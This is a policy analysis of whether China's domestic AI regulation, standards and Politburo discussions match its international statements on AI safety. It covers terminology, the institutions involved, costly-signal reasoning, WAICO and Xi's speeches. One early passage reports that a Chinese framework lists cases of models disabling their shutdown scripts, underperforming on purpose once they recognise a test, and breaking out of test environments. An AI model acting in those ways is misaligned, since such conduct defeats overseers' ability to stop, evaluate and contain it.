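# Does China's conduct on AI at home match what it says about AI safety abroad?

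## What would show that China means what it says about AI safety?

China and the United States are the two leading developers of AI, and China has issued binding rules on it since 2022. The Chinese government also campaigns abroad for caution. In October 2023 Xi Jinping, the head of the Communist Party and of the state, introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles that includes a call to keep AI under human control. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai as a body for joint governance. Other governments have to decide how far to rely on these statements. A government that cared about the dangers of AI might use the same words as one that only wanted to look responsible, so conduct at home is better evidence, provided one knows what the words mean, who said them and which acts would be hard to fake.

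### The risks in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk that these models cause mass harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by carrying out large cyberattacks. It also includes loss of control (失控, *shikong*), in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it.

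Chinese experts discuss all of this in terms that a Western specialist would recognise. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment points to a 2021 paper co-authored by Wen Gao, a computer scientist who has lectured the Politburo on AI. The paper argued that an AI able to improve itself would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Official texts have since become concrete. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, did worse on purpose once they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

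The phrase "loss of control" can still mislead. The 2025 edition of the same framework also uses it to describe knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons reaching people who might use it to do harm. That is misuse by people, and a model that obeyed every instruction could contribute to it.

### One word for safety and security

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes that Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In English, safety concerns harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. Chinese officials also use *anquan* for the political security of the Party.

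Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must be *anquan*, reliable, and controllable. *Anquan* can be translated as "safe", which suggests concern about faulty machines, or as "secure", which suggests concern about foreign suppliers and hostile powers. Sheehan judged from the context that leaders for a long time meant "secure", with the emphasis on national security and sovereign control over the technology.

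Official translations do not settle whether the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means "safety" or "security". On the cover of TC260's latest framework, it is translated as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* also uses both words. A principle about balancing "development and security" appears next to one about "AI safety risks". Some translators give both meanings, such as Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI and writes "safety/security".

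Context often narrows the meaning of *anquan*. The word appears in a clause on AI in the Third Plenum decision of July 2024, a Party blueprint for economic and social policy that is issued about every five years. The official English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds closer to regulation. To work out which kind of *anquan* the Party meant, he looked at the clause's position in the document. It is in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety and directly after cybersecurity, while a separate section covers AI-generated content. He concluded that the clause concerns large-scale threats to the public, not political speech. It remained unclear which threats, because an official explainer discussed jobs, privacy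 and international norms, while a later article in the *People's Daily* called for research on keeping large models controllable.

### Who speaks for China

The Party centre (Xi, the Politburo and the wider Central Committee) sets the line that every other body must follow. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that line into plans and regulations and runs the ministries. The National People's Congress passes laws. The foreign ministry does much of the talking abroad, and its priorities are diplomatic. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical specialists, China sent a delegation weighted towards foreign affairs, and the talks stalled.

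The most important domestic regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which began by managing internet content and now leads on AI rules. It guides TC260, the committee that writes most of the technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy after 2017 but has since lost influence, though one of its vice ministers represented China at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The industry ministry has its own experts and a stake in standards for the sector. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, advocates economic growth. Singer and Sheehan note that it signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. This shows its influence, since signature order is one measure of rank in the Chinese bureaucracy.

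Chinese scientists have more influence on policy than their American counterparts, because academics fill the government's advisory committees. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, has signed several international warnings about extreme risks, but his signature commits no one else. In February 2025, leading institutions founded the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which is framed as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

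### Which documents carry force

Du (2020) sorts Chinese legal texts into four levels: the constitution, laws, the State Council's administrative regulations and their equivalents, and local and departmental regulations. These levels leave out Party decisions and technical standards, which both matter a great deal for AI. A working order for AI policy, from most to least authoritative, is as follows.

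| Document | Issued by | Force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee | Directs all state bodies, but is not itself law | Third Plenum decision, 2024 |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, and above all regulations | Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental regulation | CAC or a ministry, often jointly | Binding within the issuer's powers | Generative AI rules, 2023 |
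| Standard | Mostly TC260 | Technical detail, which bites when a regulator demands compliance | Basic security requirements for generative AI, 2025 |
| Framework | TC260 | Not binding | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 |

A legal measure's rank is only a rough guide to its effect. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes Article 20 as an instruction to the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk prevention, without detailed duties for companies. A lower-ranking departmental regulation that can keep a product off the market has more effect. Similarly, People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee ratified the agreement establishing WAICO. Ratification carries more weight than a speech, but founding an organisation does not limit what a Chinese company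 may train.

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that China still had no dedicated national AI law in early November 2026, and that an NDRC official promised to speed up comprehensive legislation. The State Council had already put such legislation on its 2026 agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Until the government publishes a draft, these promises count as statements rather than conduct.

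Frameworks are at the bottom of the table, but they can matter more than their lack of force suggests. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called version 3.0 a ruler that regulators can hold up against companies. Frameworks also lead to standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and that ten days after the second it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Observers can check whether warnings about catastrophic risk also move from frameworks into standards and then regulation, or stay in frameworks that bind no one.

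### Consistency and sincerity

China's conduct could match what it says about AI safety without its officials being sincere. A government might, for example, test its models strictly because foreign customers want safe products. Leaders might also sincerely fear losing control of AI but fail to make provincial governments or companies act on that concern.

Consistency is easier to establish than sincerity because it can be checked against texts, budgets and products. Judging sincerity requires inferring a motive, and the intended audience is a useful clue. Sheehan and Singer asked whether the 2025 framework was meant for foreigners or for Chinese officials and companies. It came with an English translation, and TC260 had tied the first edition to Xi's global initiative. But TC260 released the 2025 framework during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later,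 and the first edition had already led to domestic standards. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the audience was mainly domestic, which makes it more likely that the text reflects what officials think.

### Four explanations of the record

If China is sincere about catastrophic risk, its leaders should say roughly the same things in private as in public. Its binding rules should cover biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and the government should fund safety testing. It should also put safety first at least sometimes when doing so slows a product or an industry. If it warned about the risks for years and never did this, that would be strong evidence against its sincerity.

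The second possibility is that China uses safety talk to gain standing, win export markets and keep a place in forums where others write the rules. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, quotes an official expert commentary that says one purpose of the 2025 framework is to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" so that Chinese AI can expand abroad. If so, China would make many safety statements to foreign audiences but stop acting on safety where it conflicted with other goals. Colville's test case is open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A real fix for their misuse would probably make them less accessible, and openness is part of China's national strategy. But the commentary is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that believed in its framework would also want foreigners to trust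 it.

China may instead be sincere but mean something different by safety, in which case enforcement should be strict and aimed mainly at political content. Colville also makes this case in an earlier China Media Project article on a pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. The pledge's Chinese title uses only the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, while the English text uses "safety and security". Ten of the 17 signatories also contributed to a standard that lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. The Party also has a saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which makes fast development itself a form of *anquan*. Sheehan's reading of the Third Plenum clause is the main evidence that China's meaning of safety extends beyond political content.

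Finally, China's agencies may have different aims, in which case the record doesn't reflect a single intention. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI always to remain under human control, and over the following year the CAC wrote its first AI regulations, which covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If this explanation is right, policy should vary with the agency in charge and over time. Singer and Sheehan find that it does vary over time, with Beijing tightening control when it feels technologically strong and loosening it when it feels behind.

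These explanations can overlap. Supporters of all four views can quote the same paragraph of principles, in which TC260 calls innovation the first priority, gives development and *anquan* equal weight, and promises work on shared norms for catastrophic risks.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely a sincere government is to take it than an insincere one. A small calculation, in which **all the numbers are invented**, shows the difference this makes. It reduces the four explanations to two, that China is sincere about catastrophic risk or that it is not.

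Suppose an observer starts at 50%. China's leader then gives a speech on the dangers of AI. A sincere government would give it with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.8, since speeches are cheap and make a good impression. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of sincerity is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%.

Now suppose that China instead requires every frontier model to pass a test for catastrophic capabilities before release, and blocks the ones that fail. This delays products and angers companies, so even a sincere government might hold back. Let the probabilities be 0.4 and 0.05:

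(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.20 / 0.225 ≈ 89%.

About 18 speeches would shift the observer's estimate of China's sincerity as much as China adopting this one test, but only if each speech were independent evidence, and repetitions of an official line are not independent. Using the same numbers, if China could have adopted the test and did not, the estimate would fall only from 50% to 39%, because even a sincere government would probably not have adopted it.

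Real cases are harder to judge. China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier risks from the 2023 summit in Britain, looks like the speech in this example. As Sheehan observes, the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, and Beijing had a separate reason to sign because it feared being excluded from international rule-making.

### Where the method is weak

Secrecy limits what outsiders can observe. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that China's standards body often waits months to publish new standards. The body completed two standards, on training data and data labelling, in April 2025, and CSET had found no public full text of either by that December. Testing for dangerous capabilities may be even more secret, so an outsider who sees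 no such testing should lower the estimate by less than the example suggests.

Data on enforcement are harder to find than the rules themselves. CSET considers it unclear how far Chinese companies, which are rushing to build new models, will follow the standards, if at all. A strict rule that nobody enforces is little better evidence of commitment than a speech, and outsiders may be unable to tell it from a rule that works.

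Most acts also have several motives. A pre-release test might help exports or give the Party more control over companies. If those benefits raised the probability of an insincere government adopting the test from 0.05 to 0.2, the probability that China is sincere in the example would drop from 89% to 67%. The best guide to the test's purpose is then what it covers, because a model can give every approved answer about Taiwan and still explain how to culture anthrax.

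## What has China told the world about AI safety?

Since 2023, Chinese leaders and diplomats have told foreign audiences that AI must stay under human control, that governments should manage its dangers together, and that poorer countries must share in its benefits. They have addressed most of these appeals to "all countries" or "the international community". China's own measurable promises have been of aid, such as training places and a weather-warning system. The speeches and plans do not oblige China to test a model, delay a release or let outsiders check what its companies do.

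### Warnings in 2023

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, gave one of the country's earliest and starkest warnings about AI, telling the Security Council that it could become a "runaway wild horse". He asked for risk warning and response mechanisms, for testing throughout AI's life cycle, and for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He also said that machines must not kill autonomously. The quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI. The memo collects evidence that China is willing to cooperate.

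Remarks in the Security Council are not binding, and Zhang put the duties on the international community as a whole. But the stop button is more concrete than the "human control" of later speeches, because an engineer can check whether a system has one. Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who was not speaking for the government, went further in his briefing to the Council that month and spoke of a risk that AI would cause human extinction.

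The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's foreign ministry published in October 2023, sets no deadlines or duties for China. Among other proposals, it encourages using AI to prevent AI risks and supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. Less than three years later, China founded such an institution, but as an independent body rather than a UN agency.

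The Bletchley Declaration followed in November. Its signatories, including China and the United States, agreed that AI should be safe and human-centric and that countries can best address its international risks by cooperating, but they took on no new requirements. It is the document in this series most clearly devoted to frontier AI, and China did not set its agenda.

### Aid, competition and the 2025 action plan

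China's own main initiative of 2024 dealt instead with capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI. China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, which the Assembly adopted by consensus. Such resolutions are recommendations, so this one created no legal duty for China or anyone else.

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), Xi listed what China had done for global AI governance since the 2023 initiative: the resolution, a capacity-building plan, an initiative for international cooperation on applying AI, and the proposal for WAICO. None of the four is mainly a safety measure.

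Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. He offered to have China join UN-centred talks on "robust rules". China would thus be bound only by rules it had helped to write, in an organisation whose General Assembly has a majority of developing countries. The choice of forum serves China's interests, but it is also reasonable for a technology that affects every country. Ding did not offer to slow any Chinese project in the meantime.

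The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is the longest text in the series. Its 13 points, translated in full in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), are all addressed to governments, companies, researchers and other parties in general. The plan sets no deadlines or funding amounts. Most of the points concern growth: infrastructure, data, open source, energy, and the use of AI in industry and public services. China also asked for "bold attempts and explorations" and for fewer technical barriers.

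Point 10 is about *anquan*, which is translated as either "security" or "safety". This version has a "security governance framework", while the foreign ministry's English version, which MIRI quotes, has a "safety governance framework". China proposed a system for testing and assessing AI risks, different rules for different levels of risk, shared information on threats, emergency response mechanisms, and more spending on research to make AI interpretable and safe. A government that adopted all of this would have a fair part of a policy on catastrophic risk. But the plan uses weak verbs ("explore", "promote", "advocate") and doesn't mention loss of control, biological weapons, or military AI.

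The plan also lists respect for sovereignty among its guiding principles and repeats it in the point on the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. This could make catastrophic risk harder to control, because an agreement on what companies may train would need outside checks on compliance, and a government can cite sovereignty to refuse them. The plan takes one modest step in the other direction by including, among the ways to help developing countries, platforms on which countries would recognise each other's security assessments.

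### What WAICO can do

On the day China released the plan, it also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should form a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) later described the proposal as an answer to calls from the Global South to close the digital and AI divide. At a government press conference on the subject in June 2026, a deputy head of the NDRC, the economic planner, explained China's efforts on AI governance (Zhao, 2026). He spoke of training programmes and open source, and said that China rejected "technological monopolies".

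Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

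WAICO's founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Chinese state television reported that eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, had signed by the end of July. The United States was not a founding member, so WAICO could spread standards and technology widely without reaching China's main competitor in frontier AI.

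Xinhua's Chinese-language account of 19 July sets out three priorities. The first is capacity building. The second is matching supply with demand, so that countries can combine their strengths, apply AI in their industries and build open-source projects together. The third is supporting the United Nations and a fair system of global governance. Xinhua also reassured possible members that joining would not bring "unnecessary constraints and limits" on their AI development. The word "unnecessary" allows for some constraints, but Xinhua named none.

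*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists similar functions: harmonised technical standards, systems that work together, and support for open source. Harmonising standards could lead to safety rules if WAICO adopted standards for testing dangerous models, but its published priorities do not commit it to doing so.

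China has gone further with WAICO than with any other proposal in this series, since it signed and ratified an agreement. But a government that cared only about influence and markets would have had just as much reason to found the organisation.

### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

The day after the signing, Xi opened the World AI Conference and made four "observations". The first was about innovation, and he urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" through open source and the use of AI across industry. The second was about risk. He said governments should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, guard against abuse and malicious use, and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Third, he said AI should not erode cultural diversity. Fourth, he called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" that recognised the role of the UN and helped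 the Global South. Near the end of the speech he returned to risk and said governments must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control".

This was a clear statement about catastrophic risk from the person who sets the Party line, and Xi made it to an audience that had come largely to hear about development. The following sentence from his second observation has attracted less attention:

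> we should jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI

He added that no country should put its own security above that of others. Xi named no one, but he was most likely objecting to the American policy of restricting exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. MIRI's memo quotes the call for human control from the same paragraph but stops just before the sentence about security, so its readers don't learn that Xi wanted governments to ease restrictions on China as well as tighten their control over AI.

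These two requests do not have to conflict, because someone can believe that AI is dangerous and also that export controls have more to do with rivalry than with danger. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, national security would be a good reason to withhold its weights, but Xi gave no rule for telling such a case from "overstretching". He also asked for more open source in the same speech, without saying whether any model should stay closed.

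Xi's promises on behalf of China were all about aid. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars. It would also build centres for AI applications with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI system for weather warnings. Outsiders will be able to check by 2031 whether China has kept these promises.

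Xi said that China was "continuously improving" its laws, policies and ethical principles to make sure that AI was safe, secure and controllable. This is a claim about China's conduct at home, so evidence can contradict it, unlike an appeal to all humanity.

*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General echoed Xi's proposals. The ministry combines their speeches into one paragraph of praise, which shows how China wanted the meeting to look but reveals little about what each guest thought of loss of control over AI.

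### Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026

In November, Xi spoke about AI to three audiences in two days while China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026), he told business leaders that cooperation on AI could turn innovation into growth, and presented China as a huge testing ground for robots and self-driving cars. The next day, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC* (Xi, 2026), he told the heads of government that AI and the digital economy were "engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged the "broad application of AI". In that passage, "secure" refers to cross-border data flows.

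The emphasis changed when Xi met Donald Trump that afternoon. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This would bind both countries, but only to talks. The word for "safety" in the Chinese version is again *anquan*.

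Xi had said much the same at the White House on 24 September. According to China's account of those talks, he proposed that the two sides continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and prevent the misuse of AI. He also said they should each use their strengths and not put up defences against each other, a milder form of his complaint about national security. At the talks, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

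Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi could therefore call for joint control of AI with little risk that the United States would accept much of the offer or propose strict rules for both countries.

The American account of the Shenzhen talks includes an agreement on military AI that the Chinese account lacks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither the English nor the Chinese version of Xinhua's report mentions this. Xinhua may have left the agreement out, or Bessent may have read a military meaning into Xi's general sentence about human control. An earlier American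 claim also gives reason for caution. In September the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but in November Xinhua's Chinese text attributed that term to Trump and quoted Xi as still using "artificial intelligence". Until China confirms the agreement on military AI, it remains an American report of what Xi accepted.

### How the emphasis moved

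China's statements emphasized risk in 2023 and development in 2024 and 2025, except for Ding's speech, and in 2026 Xi covered both in one address. Differences in audience explain much of this apparent trend. Zhang talked about threats at the Security Council because it deals with threats to peace. Developing countries want access to technology, and China offers it in the texts meant for them. Xi raised human control with the president of the United States, the other leading AI power, and growth with executives, a day apart.

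Every government adapts its speeches to its audience, so the differences in China's are weak evidence of insincerity. Xi also spoke of loss of control in his Shanghai speech, at a conference where he was courting the Global South, which suggests that China does not save its warnings for the West. The theme of sovereignty has changed least. It appears in the 2025 plan as respect for each country's choices, and in 2026 as resistance to other countries' security controls.

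### Five claims that evidence can test

Most of what China has said abroad about AI safety is advice to everyone, including itself, so it is fair to ask whether China follows it. Five of its claims are specific enough to test, as long as one decides in advance what would count for and against each.

| Claim | Who made it | Conduct that would support it | Conduct that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
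| AI stays under human control | Zhang in 2023, Xi in 2026 | Regulators make developers test whether people can stop a model, and hold back models that fail | Developers release frontier models without such tests, and no regulator objects |
| The state monitors, warns and responds | The 2025 action plan, Xi in July 2026 | Agencies test for dangerous capabilities, collect incident reports and rehearse emergencies | Monitoring covers political content and little else |
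| AI is people-centred | Xi in July and September 2026 | People can refuse or challenge uses of AI that harm them, including uses by the state | The state exempts itself from the limits that it sets for companies |
| Reckless competition is wrong | Ding in 2025 | China accepts a delay or a loss of market share for the sake of safety | Targets and subsidies reward speed, with no safety condition |
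| Military AI is restrained | Zhang in 2023 | The military gives up weapons that it could otherwise build | The military acquires weapons that select and attack people without further human action |

Each claim is worded loosely enough for China to interpret it in more than one way. "Human control" does not specify which humans. A surveillance system that does exactly what the police want is under human control, so China could fully keep the first promise while breaking the third. Monitoring is probably the easiest claim to check, because agencies, budgets and reporting duties leave evidence.

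Ding warned about competition among countries, so Beijing can answer that it is only keeping up with the United States, and American officials can say the same about China. The useful test is therefore whether China has ever slowed its AI development when safety required it, regardless of which country started the competition.

The military claim has the least support in these texts. It rests on Zhang's sentence about machine killing, Bessent's report, and a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The 2025 action plan omits the subject, and Xi did not mention weapons in his Shanghai speech.

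## What do China's leaders tell their own officials about AI?

Part of what Xi Jinping tells Chinese officials about AI is public, because the Communist Party publishes accounts of its leaders' meetings. Since April 2025, these accounts have included the safety measures that Xi recommends abroad, in nearly the same words. They also include instructions to master advanced chips and spread AI through industry. These instructions usually come before the safety measures and take up more space.

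### What a study session is

Roughly every six weeks the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, hears an expert lecture on one subject, and then Xi speaks. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, Party staff choose a lecturer who suits Xi's priorities and may hold three rehearsals. The sessions therefore rarely introduce new policy. Officials learn from them what Xi already thinks, and ministries sometimes quote him later, as the industry ministry did in 2021 when its guidance on blockchain cited a 2019 session. The research firm Trivium China estimates in *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) that about a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions were about technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023.

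Outsiders do not see the lecture or the discussion. They get a summary of Xi's remarks from the state news agency Xinhua and sometimes, months later, a longer text in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Even the longer text may be incomplete. *Qiushi* printed *Xi Jinping's Speech to the Politburo Study Session on the Digital Economy* (Xi, 2022) three months after the meeting and described it as the "main part" of the speech. If a phrase is missing from a summary, Xi may still have said it.

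### The AI sessions of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo held its first session on AI on 31 October 2018. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the official account in English. According to that account, Xi began with AI's importance in international competition, then discussed basic research and core technologies, then industry, and then public services, where he asked for "deep application" of AI in public security. Near the end he told officials to prevent potential risks and make sure that AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable". The two sentences on risk make up about 7% of the account of his speech.

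The second AI session took place on 25 April 2025, a few months after models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed the world. Its official subject was the "development and supervision" of AI. The headline of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) mentions self-reliance, applications and "orderly development", but not supervision. The table shows how much of the account covers each topic, measured in characters of the Chinese text printed in the newsletter Sinocism.

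| Order | Topic | Share of the account of Xi's speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's importance, and China's progress and weaknesses | 25% |
| 2 | Self-reliance in core technology, including chips | 15% |
| 3 | Use of AI in industry, data and computing power | 16% |
| 4 | Funding, education and talent | 16% |
| 5 | Risk | 13% |
| 6 | International cooperation | 15% |

Risk received the least space, about 75 words in English translation. The passage was about the same length in 2018, but its share of the account had almost doubled since then because the rest had become shorter.

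Xi had also become more specific about risk. He called AI's risks "unprecedented", told officials to speed up work on laws and ethical rules, and asked for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session that no Chinese leader had called the risks unprecedented before. They found similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the national emergency plan revised that February. Xi had also raised AI safety on 28 February, at a session on building a "safer China", as AI Safety in China reported. The April language therefore seems to have grown out of domestic emergency planning rather than diplomacy.

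But Xi did not name any particular danger. In the same forum, Helen Toner of CSET noted that the account did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo had discussed the risks of frontier AI.

The choice of lecturers offers another hint. Wen Gao, who spoke in 2018, later co-authored the paper on self-improving AI described earlier. The 2025 lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is a computer vision specialist from Xi'an Jiaotong University who had called AI a double-edged sword. ChinaTalk's contributor took the two choices as a good sign for China's efforts to reduce risk. Toner thought Zheng's selection suggested that the newest systems were not the Politburo's main interest, because his field is not the one that is booming. Zheng warned in July 2025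 that AI able to improve itself repeatedly could escape human control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference, but it is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing in April.

### AI as a means of control

On 28 November 2025 the Politburo studied how to govern the internet. Xi wanted "mainstream values" to shape what people see online, and he told officials to crack down on "online chaos". Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) mentions AI in one short passage, where Xi said it brought new challenges for this work but also "supporting conditions". CSET, which translated the account, concluded that he sees AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet.

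This supports the view that *anquan* means political security above all. But the session was about internet governance, so it would have covered public opinion whatever Xi thought about biological weapons, and it can't prove that he cares only about content. It shows that he wants AI to be controllable partly so that the Party can use it to control other things.

### What the January 2026 summary left out

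The Politburo study session of 30 January 2026 was about "future industries", which include quantum technology, biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robotics. Xi told officials to balance development and security and "guard against related risks", according to the official summary translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). The summary does not specify the risks.

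About four months later, *Qiushi* published a longer version, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). In the fifth and last point of the Chinese text, Xi again asked for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. He also named three new risks that officials should prepare for: technology getting out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data.

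The summary of Xi's remarks that foreigners would read first did not mention loss of control. The phrase appeared months later in a journal for Party members, which suggests that Chinese leaders don't talk about the risk only to impress foreigners. The omission may not have been deliberate, since the summary also lacks Xi's warning to local governments against "burning money" on fashionable projects. Xi was also speaking about new technologies in general, so the phrase could apply to an engineered microbe as well as to an AI system.

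*Qiushi*'s editors could also have added the phrase before publication. There is some evidence that it was already in use. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* reported on 2 February that state media had mentioned AI "loss of control" after a leadership study session.

### The Third Plenum decision

A Central Committee decision gives officials tasks, unlike a study session, which conveys Xi's views. In July 2024, the Third Plenum decision included a 12-character instruction to establish a system for AI safety oversight (建立人工智能安全监管制度). Sheehan read this clause as concerning large-scale threats to the public. The same paragraph covers the hazards he pointed to, such as unsafe food, biological threats and cyberattacks, as well as disaster relief and workplace accidents.

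The other hazards in the paragraph can all injure or kill people, or disrupt services they depend on, and China already has agencies that inspect for them and respond to emergencies. Listing AI with them suggests that the Party wanted a similar system for it. The official study materials support this interpretation. According to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the safety research group FAR.AI, Xi and other members of the Politburo's Standing Committee co-edited the materials, which call for "forward looking prevention" to minimise the risks.

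Progress was slow at first. In spring 2025, ChinaTalk's contributor could point only to CnAISDA, which they considered mostly a forum for talking to foreigners. That October, China added Article 20 to its Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the article is in a chapter on general support for cybersecurity. By autumn 2026, TC260 had published its third safety framework and, according to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the AI regulator had flagged biological risks and loss of control.

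These parts of a supervision system come from several bodies, and the national AI law that might connect them has been promised but not yet enacted. The decision gives officials until 2029 to complete its reforms, so they have not missed the deadline.

### The same words at home and abroad

Readers can compare the summary of Xi's April 2025 remarks to the Politburo with the full text of his Shanghai keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026).

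| Subject | To the Politburo, April 2025 | In Shanghai, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Officials must speed up work on laws, policies, application norms and ethical principles | China is "continuously improving" the same four things |
| Safety systems | Technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response | The same three, together with laws, for all countries |
| Aim | AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable | The same, and AI "always under human control" |
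| Dangers | "Unprecedented" risks, without examples | "Inherent and secondary risks", malicious use and loss of control |
| Rivalry | China must gain an advantage and master high-end chips | Countries must not overstretch the idea of national security |

The two texts use identical Chinese wording for the three safety systems and the list of four kinds of rules. Xi gave the instructions to his own officials about 15 months before he offered them to the world. He would have had little reason to tell his officials first if the safety language were meant only for foreign audiences.

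Xi's remarks to the Politburo were not fully private, because he knew that Xinhua would publish a summary and that foreigners would study it. Party speechwriters also reuse a leader's phrases, so the keynote adds little independent evidence that he believes them. The comparison does show that Xi has told officials to build what he recommends to others.

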